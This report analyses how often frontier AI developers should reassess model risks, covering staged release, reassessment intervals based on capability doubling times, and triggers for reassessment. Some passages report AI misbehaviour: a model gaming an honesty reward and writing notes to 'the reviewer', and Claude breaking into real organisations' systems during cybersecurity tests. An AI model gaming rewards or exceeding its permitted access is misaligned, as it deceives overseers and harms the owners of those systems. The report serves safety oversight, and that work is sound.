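OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so developers also need to learn from careful use. Both companies' experience supports this. Testing beforehand remains just as important, because early users can only provide useful warnings if the failures are small enough to recover from.

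### Which version to test before release

Before release, a developer needs to test the version outsiders will get, not only earlier checkpoints. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. Early access gives a developer time to fix the problems testers find, but the developer still has to check that the fixes work in the final version and haven't broken anything else.

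For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported results from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place, unless it stated otherwise. It also looked at trends across earlier snapshots. An unexpected drop in the final snapshot's results might mean that the model had become safer or that something was wrong with the test.

Developers need to test the final model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose it gives useful answers to 60 of 100 dangerous biology questions without filters, and to 3 with them. The first number measures what someone could get by stealing the weights or defeating the filters, and the second measures what an ordinary user can get. A company that tests only with the filters on could mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

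Testers also need to give the model any tools that customers will be able to give it, such as web browsing or the ability to run code. A business that builds its own product on an OpenAI model may not use the instructions and software that restrain the model in ChatGPT. One model can therefore need several judgements of its risk. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

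Repeating every slow test after every small change would make release almost impossible. One workable rule is to run the slow tests on a near-final version, then run the quick tests on both that version and the final one. If the near-final model scores 38% on a quick test and the final one scores 39%, a company might keep the results of the slow tests. If the final one scores 46%, it should repeat the slow tests. Before it sees the scores, the company should decide how large a difference it will accept. Even then, similar scores on quick tests can't show that two versions behave alike in a ten-hour session.

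### How long testing takes

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. More specific tests, such as those of whether a model can provide a skill that would-be weapon-makers lack, take from a few days to a couple of weeks once testers receive the model version, and longer if the results are worrying. The slowest studies compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, and the Forum calls them extremely resource-intensive and perhaps not feasible for every model. These estimates date from April 2025, and automation may have shortened some of the work since.

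A company should therefore set the release date by counting forward from the day the final version is ready. If testing takes two weeks and the company allows another week to fix problems and retest, a version finished on 1 June can't be released before 22 June. If the version is a week late, the release should be a week later too. Keeping the original date would cut the time for testing and fixes by a third, even though the company hasn't decided that the model needs less testing.

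The Forum suggests that developers might run the slowest studies periodically on representative models rather than before each release. This saves a lot of time, but the results are useful for a new model only if its abilities are close to those of the model studied.

Few figures on actual testing periods are public, and they measure different things.

| Model | Known period | What the period covers | Source |
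|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months | Internal use and safety testing before release | Delaney and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Several months | Outside testers' access to changing snapshots | OECD |
| GPT-5 | Three weeks | METR's access before release | Delaney and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Alignment review before wider internal use | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Six weeks | From internal availability to the announcement | Anthropic |

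The three-week figure for GPT-5 covers one outside group's access, and OpenAI may have tested the model for longer itself, as Delaney and colleagues note, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI cut its testing from six months to three weeks. Delaney and colleagues think more recent models have probably had shorter periods of internal use than GPT-4, but that the exact length is often unknown. Anthropic had tested earlier snapshots of Mythos Preview during training and kept changing the model after staff got access, so the six weeks given for that model aren't strictly a testing period.

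The stronger evidence of a cut in testing time comes from press reports. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI now allowed days for safety testing, when it had once allowed months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes one who called the change reckless. Testers know how long they were given, even if they may not see everything that happens elsewhere in the company.

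OpenAI answered that automation had made up for much of the lost time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, because many machines can work through the questions at once. Automation saves much less time when a study requires novices to learn laboratory work, or when an expert needs a few days to see why a result looks odd. The length of testing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI tested too little, but the company could have answered its critics better by saying which tests it had sped up and which it had dropped.

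By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both described failures that their automated tests missed but that appeared during longer use. These failures weaken the argument from automation, at least for models that work by themselves for hours.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can gain time for testing by giving a model to a few people first. The Frontier Model Forum mentions giving access to trusted partners or outside testers, running small experiments with users, and setting low usage limits. If early results suggest little risk, slower tests can continue during this period. Some developers also start with safeguards strong enough for the worst result they expect, and relax them if the tests turn out better.

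The arithmetic from the 24-hour review also helps a company decide how fast to expand. If it sees no serious accident in n comparable sessions, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. If partners complete 3,000 sessions without a serious accident, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The company should then be prepared for as many as 30 accidents if the next stage has 30,000 sessions, or 3,000 if it goes straight to 3 million. Expanding in smaller steps lets it learn more before it takes on more risk.

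Releasing a model to a small group first helps predict the risks of wider release only if the next group of users resembles the first, and for misuse it usually doesn't. Anthropic reports that small-scale use of Mythos Preview by outside partners led to no reports of serious alignment incidents. That is some evidence about accidents but almost none about how criminals would use the model, because a company picks its partners partly for their good intentions. To learn about misuse at this stage, the company has to pay people to attack the safeguards as a determined criminal would.

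Staging also depends on being able to return to an earlier stage. The Forum points out that being able to change a deployment quickly helps with harms that grow gradually, but not with sudden, severe ones. A company can tighten a filter after attempted fraud rises, but it can't undo a biological attack. It therefore needs evidence about that risk before the first stage that would give an attacker access.

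Each stage therefore needs a condition for moving on and another for going back, both set in advance. For example, a company might require four weeks of partner use, completed expert tests and no unresolved serious incident before it opens access to paying customers. If it only sets dates, access will widen regardless of what the earlier stages reveal. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't go back, so it has to finish the slow tests before publishing.

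## Setting the interval between regular reassessments

A developer with no launch planned still needs a deadline for its next risk assessment. The right deadline depends mainly on how fast dangerous abilities grow. An annual review might suit abilities that double every ten years, but it would be too infrequent for abilities that double every four months, which would grow eightfold between reviews.

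### A formula for the longest safe interval

Suppose that a capability doubles every D months and that a developer tests it every T months. The developer needs another L months to finish the tests, reach a decision and carry it out. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level on the day of the test. Nobody looks again for T months, and nobody acts for another L. By then the capability has grown by a factor of

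2^((T + L) / D)

The safety buffer B is the capability threshold divided by the alarm level. For example, a developer that sets its threshold at tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and its alarm at 8 hours, has a buffer of 2. Growth between one test and the decision after the next must not exceed the buffer, so the longest safe interval is

T = D × log2(B) − L

Here log2(B) is the number of doublings that fit inside the buffer. If a capability doubles every four months and a decision takes one month, a buffer of 2 allows an interval of 4 − 1 = 3 months. A buffer of 4 fits two doublings, so it allows 8 − 1 = 7 months.

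The drawback of the longer interval is that, with the alarm at a quarter of the threshold, a developer may have to strengthen its safeguards eight months before they are necessary, instead of four. A wide buffer therefore suits a company that finds assessments burdensome but can strengthen its safeguards easily.

The delay can use up the whole interval. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of METR's evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, because test software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to check whether the model cheated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, so one month is a realistic value for L if the developer only needs to hold a model back. A security upgrade that takes another three months raises L to four months. With a buffer of 2, the interval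 is then zero, and no testing schedule is fast enough. The developer has to widen the buffer or have the upgrade ready beforehand, which is another reason for the early preparation that Campos and colleagues recommend.

The interval can also change from one assessment to the next. A developer can divide the threshold by the latest score and use the result as B. With a threshold of 32 hours, a four-month doubling time and a one-month delay, a score of 4 hours allows 11 months until the next assessment, a score of 16 hours allows three months, and a score of 24 hours allows about 20 days. Similarly, if a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic's 2025 policy let the official in charge cap further training at less than the usual amount until stronger safeguards were in place.

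### How fast capabilities double

The best-known estimate of D comes from METR, which gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds at a task based on how long the task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

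In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The table shows how much a capability grows at each rate, assuming no delay. Its last column gives the longest safe interval, assuming a buffer of 2 and a delay of one month.

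| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times | 1.9 months |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 3 months |
| 7 months | METR, since 2019 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6 months |

At a four-month doubling time, a developer that assessed once a year and took a month to decide would need a buffer of 9.5, meaning it would have to raise the alarm when a model had about a tenth of the ability that worried it. If it assessed every six months instead, it would need a buffer of 3.4.

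Four months is a sensible starting point for the interval, provided the developer also checks what would happen if the doubling time were 89 days. Switching to a new set of tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The shorter estimate rests on few models, since METR re-estimated only 14 with the new tasks.

The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, including tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

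An error of that size is larger than a buffer of 2. A developer using a buffer of 4 to guard against it would have only 4 / 2.3, or about 1.7, left for growth. At a four-month doubling time, its interval would fall from seven months to about two. Such an error is most likely for the strongest models, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and used estimates for the others.

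The statistical uncertainty is also very wide for the most capable models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a difference equal to 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

METR said that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it was still using in summer 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, but also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once a model reaches the ceiling of a test, its developer can't tell how much of the buffer is left. Anthropic had a good rule for this uncertainty in 2025. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the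 model had crossed it.

### Different dangers, different rates

METR's trend describes computer work, so a developer that applies it to biological weapons is guessing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer. Models still do badly at some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The trend is therefore a better guide to hacking than to laboratory work, where an experiment may take weeks to show whether a model's advice was good.

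It may overstate progress even in AI research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

Progress looks faster when measured at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

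The relevant success rate depends on the danger. A hacker who can easily try again gains a lot from an agent that succeeds one time in four. Someone who needs a long series of steps to go right, and can't check them along the way, needs a far more reliable agent. The developer should choose the rate before calculating D, because otherwise it can pick the rate that gives the more convenient interval.

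### When the pace itself changes

The formula assumes that D stays the same until the next assessment, but recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that it may not. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied the company's research for 11 weeks and found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research.

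Suppose a company set a three-month interval based on a four-month doubling time, and its progress then became 1.9 times as fast. The doubling time would fall to 2.1 months and the longest safe interval to 1.1 months. Cutting the doubling time nearly in half shortens the interval by almost two-thirds because the month of delay stays the same.

The true figure could be quite different. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. In the example, speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.9 would give intervals of more than 11 weeks and less than two weeks. The benchmark index also doesn't measure task length, so the conversion is rough. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October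 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative.

Staff impressions are also inconclusive. Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, far more than the speed-up in the benchmarks.

A developer can at least estimate D from all of its models, including those it hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A developer that sets its interval from public results would therefore be using a slower trend than the one in its own data.

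### What the formula leaves out

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response to METR's findings that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Speed clearly matters, but risk doesn't necessarily double when capability does. A model that moves from five-minute tasks to ten-minute tasks may be no more useful to someone trying to build a weapon, while a move from 8-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks might get that person past the step where most people fail. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, for example if a company gives a model to ten times as many people or somebody publishes a way around its filters.

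Doubling also makes little sense for a test with a maximum score of 100%. If scores rise by a steady number of points, the developer can divide the buffer by the monthly rise instead. With an alarm at 30%, a threshold at 40% and a rise of 2.5 points a month, the buffer lasts four months. Subtracting a one-month delay again leaves an interval of three months.

The more serious problem is that capabilities increase in jumps. METR's trend is a smooth line fitted to separate releases, and any one of them may be well above it. According to Lee, Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the previous leader's horizon within two months, when a four-month doubling time would have predicted growth of about 1.4 times. A release like that uses up a buffer of 2 on the day it comes out.

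Regular reassessment therefore can't replace the assessments before training, internal use and release, but it gives a company a date on which to assess its models together. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An assessor who looked at each model alone could miss what they might do when employees ran them all at once.

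### The older rule: fourfold effective compute or six months

In March 2025, METR compared 12 companies' safety policies and found that nine addressed when or how often to run evaluations. Some developers used to measure the interval partly by the amount of training, not just by time, as Anthropic's rule did.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would assess a model comprehensively if, since the last such assessment, effective compute had risen fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the official in charge decided otherwise. Anthropic has since moved to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

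Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If a company doubles the computing power used for training and also finds a method that gets twice as much out of each calculation, effective compute rises fourfold. The new model should perform like one trained the old way with four times the computing power. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during training by measuring performance on data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science.

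The two conditions fell due at roughly the same time, given plausible growth rates for that period. If computing power grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. The time it takes to grow fourfold is

12 × ln(4) / ln(15) ≈ 6.1 months

If algorithms contribute a factor of six instead, yearly growth is 30-fold and fourfold growth takes 4.9 months. A developer that was steadily training new models would therefore have met the compute condition after about six months or slightly less. The calendar condition mattered more for older models, which might never be trained again but could still become more capable with better prompts and tools.

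The rule also implied a minimum buffer. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by another 25% during a month of testing, bringing total growth between decisions to about fivefold. A model only a factor of three below a threshold could therefore have crossed it before the next decision. Anthropic partly covered this by requiring each comprehensive assessment to include a forecast of how much test results might improve before the next round through further training and better use of the model.

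Effective compute has since become a less reliable basis for timing reassessments. Anthropic defined it by the performance of pretrained models, so, like perplexity, it can miss gains from reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. The company acknowledged in 2025 that it had no precise measure of such improvements, which is why it used six months as a stand-in. Lorica reports that, in METR's work at Anthropic, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a developer that tracked only its computing power would have missed it.

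Effective compute should in principle account for better algorithms, but a company can only measure how much a new algorithm helps by testing the models that use it. If it has to test them anyway, it may as well test them for dangerous abilities. A single number also hides large differences between abilities. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models.

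Computing power is still useful for planning because a developer knows before a training run starts how much it will use. A company about to use ten times as much as before has good reason to hold its next assessment earlier. It can't assume, however, that nothing has changed because the increase is small.

### Review intervals in other industries

Other industries wait much longer between full reviews. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a comprehensive safety review of a nuclear power plant about every ten years, and European Union law sets ten years as the maximum. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to update their analysis of process hazards at least every five years.

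Under the standard EU schedule, a company reports on a new drug's benefits and risks every six months for its first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that.

These lengths depend partly on how fast the thing under review changes. A reactor in its thirtieth year is still largely the same reactor, and the ten-yearly review looks for slow processes such as ageing equipment and the combined effect of many small modifications. At one doubling every four months, ten years would bring 30 doublings, or about a billionfold growth. Nobody expects an AI trend to continue that long, but the calculation shows why an AI developer can't simply copy the nuclear interval.

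Reassessment intervals also depend on how much people already know. A drug's molecule stays the same, but rare side effects only become apparent once many patients have taken it, so early reports contain the most new information. AI developers are in a similar position with each new model, but they often replace a model within two years, so they would rarely reach the stage at which longer intervals make sense.

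A long interval is safer if other checks catch problems in the meantime. Chemical plants must review most process changes before making them, and drug companies must report serious suspected side effects within 15 days. The regular reviews, every five years for chemical plants and every three for drugs, are meant to catch what those checks have missed. An AI developer without reliable checks between assessments has a weaker case for a long interval, even if its models improve slowly.

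### How much shorter than the maximum

A developer may want to assess more often than the buffer requires, since some dangerous changes, such as safeguards that staff have gradually relaxed, don't show up in capability scores. Suppose that r such changes happen each year, that each causes h dollars of expected harm for every month it goes unnoticed, and that an assessment costs c. A change waits T/2 months on average for the next assessment, so the yearly cost that depends on the interval is

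12c / T + r × h × T / 2

This is lowest when

T = √(24c / (r × h))

If an assessment costs $2 million, such a change happens once every two years, and each month of delay costs $20 million, the best interval is about 2.2 months. If automation cut the cost of an assessment to $500,000, the best interval would be 1.1 months. Nobody can estimate h well for a catastrophe, so a developer shouldn't set its schedule this way. Still, the square root means that the cost of an assessment has to fall to a quarter before it is worth doing assessments twice as often.

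Staffing may be a bigger obstacle to frequent assessments than money. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. In summer 2026 it still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Companies can move staff to this work, as OpenAI did when it increased its documented research time on safety and alignment by 77% between January and September 2026. But a company that moved from six-monthly to quarterly assessments of the same depth would need twice as much assessment time, and safety researchers have other work to do.

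More assessments also mean more false alarms. If each assessment has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a developer that assesses four times a year has a 19% chance of at least one that year. With monthly assessments, the chance is 46%. Managers who have paused work because of a false alarm may be slower to pause it the next time.

The strongest objection to frequent assessments is that they may become shallow. A team that has to give its managers a full assessment every month will probably copy most of the last one and rerun old tests. Good new tests take much longer to make. METR warned in January 2026 that its set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and its update with much longer tasks came out in November. At a four-month doubling time, capability would have grown almost sixfold in those ten months. A company that reran the same tests every month during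 that time would have found the results harder and harder to interpret.

Careful investigations are also hard to fit into a short interval. METR's study at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a company on a three-month cycle would barely finish one such investigation before the next was due. Outsiders who work inside a company all year could avoid starting each one from scratch, but they would still need time to think.

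One way around this is to combine quick tests with slower reviews, as developers can for checkpoints. The developer then relies on the quick test for warning, so the buffer formula limits the interval between quick tests. The slower review can be less frequent, as long as the developer uses it to check whether the quick test still measures the right thing and whether the assumed values of D, L and B still hold.

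## Defining the events that trigger a new assessment

A company that assesses its models every three months may connect one to the internet the day after an assessment and not examine the result for 90 days. To shorten that delay, the developer can decide in advance which events will trigger a new assessment before the next scheduled one.

A developer can find its triggers by asking what would make each claim in its last assessment false. Suppose the developer judged a model safe for internal use because the model can't plan a network intrusion, has no route to the internet, and works under a monitor that reads every session. A better score on hacking tests, a new network connection, and a monitor outage should then each prompt a new assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' safety policies, has the developer list the foreseeable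 conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold whenever it explains why it accepts a model's risk.

### What a change can undermine

The table groups triggers by the part of the assessment they undermine. The rule about effective compute and training stages comes from METR's template. The other numbers are invented, and a developer would have to choose its own.

| What changes | Event | Example of a measurable wording |
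|---|---|---|
| The model | New training | Effective compute has doubled since the last test, or a stage of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning has ended |
| The model | Capability jump | The score on any test of a dangerous ability has risen by 10 percentage points |
| The model | More computation at run time | Users can spend more than twice as much computation per task as the testers did |
| Its setting | New tools or permissions | The model is about to gain the ability to change live code, spend money or reach the internet |
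| Its setting | New users | A new team is about to get access, or the number of users has doubled |
| Its safeguards | A failed control | A model or user has reached a system that the assessment treated as out of reach |
| Its safeguards | Weaker monitoring | Monitors covered less than 99% of sessions in any week |
| The evidence | Better ways to draw out abilities | A new prompt or tool has raised a test score by 5 points without further training |
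| The evidence | A flawed test | Checks have found faults in more than 5% of a test's tasks |
| The outside world | A new threat | A published method gets past the filters in more than one attempt in 20 |
| The outside world | New research or incidents | A study has removed an obstacle the assessment relied on, or another developer has reported a serious incident in a similar set-up |

Developers can easily overlook an increase in run-time computation because the model's weights stay the same. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. If that person can tell which attempt worked, an assessment that allowed only one attempt would badly understate what they could do.

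Changes in a model's behaviour can also trigger a new assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" during reinforcement learning, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks.

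A developer controls most changes to a model's setting, so it can assess them before making them. METR's template requires quick tests before a new team gets access, before the model gets new tools, and before the company uses it to run significant internal operations. Developers usually learn of failed safeguards, faulty tests and new attacks only after the fact, so they need a way to detect them quickly.

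Developers need separate triggers for changes in how well their safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study that scores developers' policies, points out that new attack methods can call for better safeguards even if the model's abilities haven't changed. A company that tracked only abilities would miss a filter's decline from blocking 99% of attacks to blocking 90%, which would let ten times as many through.

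Evidence that turns out to be wrong can affect the assessments of more than one model. A faulty test, for example, may have made several older models look safe, so the developer should reopen every assessment that relied on it, including those of models it has already released.

### Who decides that a trigger has occurred

One trigger in Anthropic's July 2026 policy depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. If Anthropic takes longer to reach that conclusion, the deadline moves back too.

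The same policy has a more observable test for its regular risk reports, which must cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A numerical threshold would make this test even clearer. For example, the 30 days could start on the first day that more than 1,000 agents worked without a person approving their actions.

A developer may also have an incentive to avoid concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses this incentive as one justification for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A trigger that only requires another week of testing creates much less of this incentive.

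Measurable triggers can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so the developer should also let a senior safety employee call for a reassessment for any reason, and record why if managers refuse. It also needs a rule for dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and software in which a model practises) as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long. Requiring a second person to approve each dismissal would take longer but make such mistakes less likely.

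### A decision tree for internal models

Delaney and colleagues offer a three-question procedure for deciding when to send a regulator a new report on the risks of internal use.

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has already released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the answer is no, the developer has nothing further to do beyond its basic reporting duties.
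2. Has something invalidated the previous safety case? The answer is automatically yes if there isn't one. Otherwise the developer checks whether the risk from the model's or insiders' means, motive or opportunity has increased. A significant, unforeseen incident also calls for a new safety case. If the old case has largely failed, the developer provides a comprehensive update within 14 days. If only part of it has failed, a targeted update is due in the same time.
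3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends another, which can largely repeat the last one if little has changed.

Suppose a company has assessed an unreleased coding model and now wants to let it search the staff handbook. Delaney and colleagues treat adding a single tool, fixing a bug or updating the model's standing instructions as minor changes that don't by themselves bring a system into scope. The safety case still holds, so the company can mention the new tool in its next quarterly report.

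A tool that lets the model start jobs on the company's training computers is also a single tool, but it gives the model a new opportunity to interfere with its successors. The company should therefore classify tools by what they allow the model to do. METR's template is stricter and requires at least a quick test before any new tool is added. Testing the handbook search might take an afternoon.

The first question makes the tree harder to use for other purposes. It compares a system with the riskiest one the company has released, so each riskier release raises the threshold for the next internal model. If criminals found a way around a public model's filters, a developer that followed the tree would stop at the first question, because a released model can't be riskier than the riskiest released model. The comparison makes sense in a guide to reports on internal use, but for a released model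 the developer should start with the second question.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the company makes five more changes to the coding model in the ten weeks after its last report:

- In week 1, the model gets permission to read all the company's code.
- In week 3, the longest session goes from two hours to eight.
- In week 6, the number of employees using it rises from 50 to 90.
- In week 8, the model may propose changes to live code, which a person must approve.
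- In week 10, software starts approving small changes automatically.

None of these looks like a new model, but the safety case relied on a person reading every change before it took effect. After week 10, the model can work for eight hours and alter live code with nobody watching. Delaney and colleagues warn that such a gradual build-up can make an internal system notably riskier than the version the developer assessed.

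When applied to the total change, the tree requires at least a targeted update within 14 days, because the system now has less oversight and more access than any released version, and the part of the safety case about opportunity no longer holds. The company may also need to repeat its tests of the model's tendencies, because results from two-hour sessions provide little evidence about eight-hour ones.

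If nobody adds up the changes, the quarterly report in week 13 is the next chance to notice. Delaney and colleagues don't specify whether the 14 days run from the change or its discovery. If they run from discovery, the update might not arrive until week 15, five weeks after the company removed the human check.

A company can catch risk that builds up over several changes by comparing each new version with the last one it assessed. Suppose four changes each raise some measure of risk by 20%, roughly doubling it in total, and the company's rule requires a reassessment after a 50% rise. The third change would trigger a reassessment if the company measured the rise from the last assessed version, but none of the four would if it measured from the previous version.

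Most changes can't easily be expressed as a percentage, so a company could assign them points instead. It might count one point for a read-only tool, a longer session or a large group of new users, three for the ability to change something, and five for removing a human check. It would then reassess when the total reaches six. In the example, this happens in week 8, before the company automates any approvals. The point values are arbitrary, but using them requires someone to keep track of the changes. After a targeted reassessment, the company should clear the points only for the changes it examined.

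In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other faults that had built up in the code. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and required a new certification for each one that staff had repaired.

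### Alert thresholds

A developer that waits to reassess a model until it notices a jump in ability may be too late, because employees or customers may have been using the model for weeks before anyone runs the test that reveals the jump. If the trigger is the capability threshold itself, the model is already dangerous when the reassessment starts.

The usual remedy is an alert threshold, which is the alarm level in the interval formula. One capability threshold in METR's template is a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. With a buffer of 2, the alert threshold would be half that, or four hours.

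The buffer also has to allow for measurement error. Suppose the capability threshold is 40% on a test of 100 questions and the alert is set at 30%. A model whose true ability is 35% should set off the alert, but by chance it will score below 30% about one time in eight. With 400 questions, the chance of a miss falls to about 2%. If the developer can't write that many good questions, it can compare the upper end of the score's margin of error, rather than the score itself, with the alert level.

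Setting the buffer in terms of training has proved difficult. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its policy's change history that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer its original policy called for, because its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence. It relied on observations and rough predictions instead. The company thought the added risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but noted that it might need proper predictions later.

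A company can limit the burden of early warnings by using more than one alert. The first might require only a more thorough test, and the second might require the company to prepare stronger safeguards. Staff would then have less reason to argue about the first alert, since a false alarm would lead only to a few days of testing.

An alert doesn't help if a single training run takes a model from below the alert level to above the capability threshold. Developers therefore need triggers based on the likely causes of such a jump as well as on test scores. METR's template, for example, requires quick tests each time effective compute doubles and after each stage of post-training, whether or not anyone has noticed a new ability.

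The developer can also act before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 because it had determined that the models "may have" a critical level of hacking ability. Acting without proof is right when further testing is itself risky, but OpenAI paused only because it was willing to admit its doubt.

### How much to redo

After a change, a developer can repeat the whole assessment (a full reassessment) or redo only the parts that the change has made unreliable (a targeted reassessment). A major new stage of training usually calls for a full reassessment, because training can alter a model's abilities, tendencies and response to safeguards all at once. If a filter fails, the developer may only need to reassess misuse by users the filter applied to.

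Delaney and colleagues would let a developer cite an expensive recent study that is still valid instead of repeating it, which makes frequent updates more practical. For example, a company that has just added a tool to its model has no reason to repeat a months-long study of whether the model helps novices in a laboratory, unless the tool could change the result.

The parts of an assessment depend on one another, so it is risky to reassess only the part that an event directly affects. Suppose a monitor misses a third of all sessions for two months. The company would need to repair the monitor and reassess the monitoring. If it had also concluded that the model behaves well because the monitor reported no incidents, that conclusion is now weaker, and the company has to reconsider its evidence about the model's tendencies as well.

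### Anthropic's response to its test incidents

Anthropic's largest reassessment of summer 2026 was a review of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began the review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 23 July, the first day of the review, Anthropic found signs that Claude might have reached the internet during tests, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

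The halt came quickly, two days after an outside warning, but Anthropic's own checks had missed incidents dating back to April. A misconfiguration had left test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards, and neither it nor the partner running the tests had noticed the open connection. A trigger that stopped a test on any unexpected internet connection could have caught the problem within minutes.

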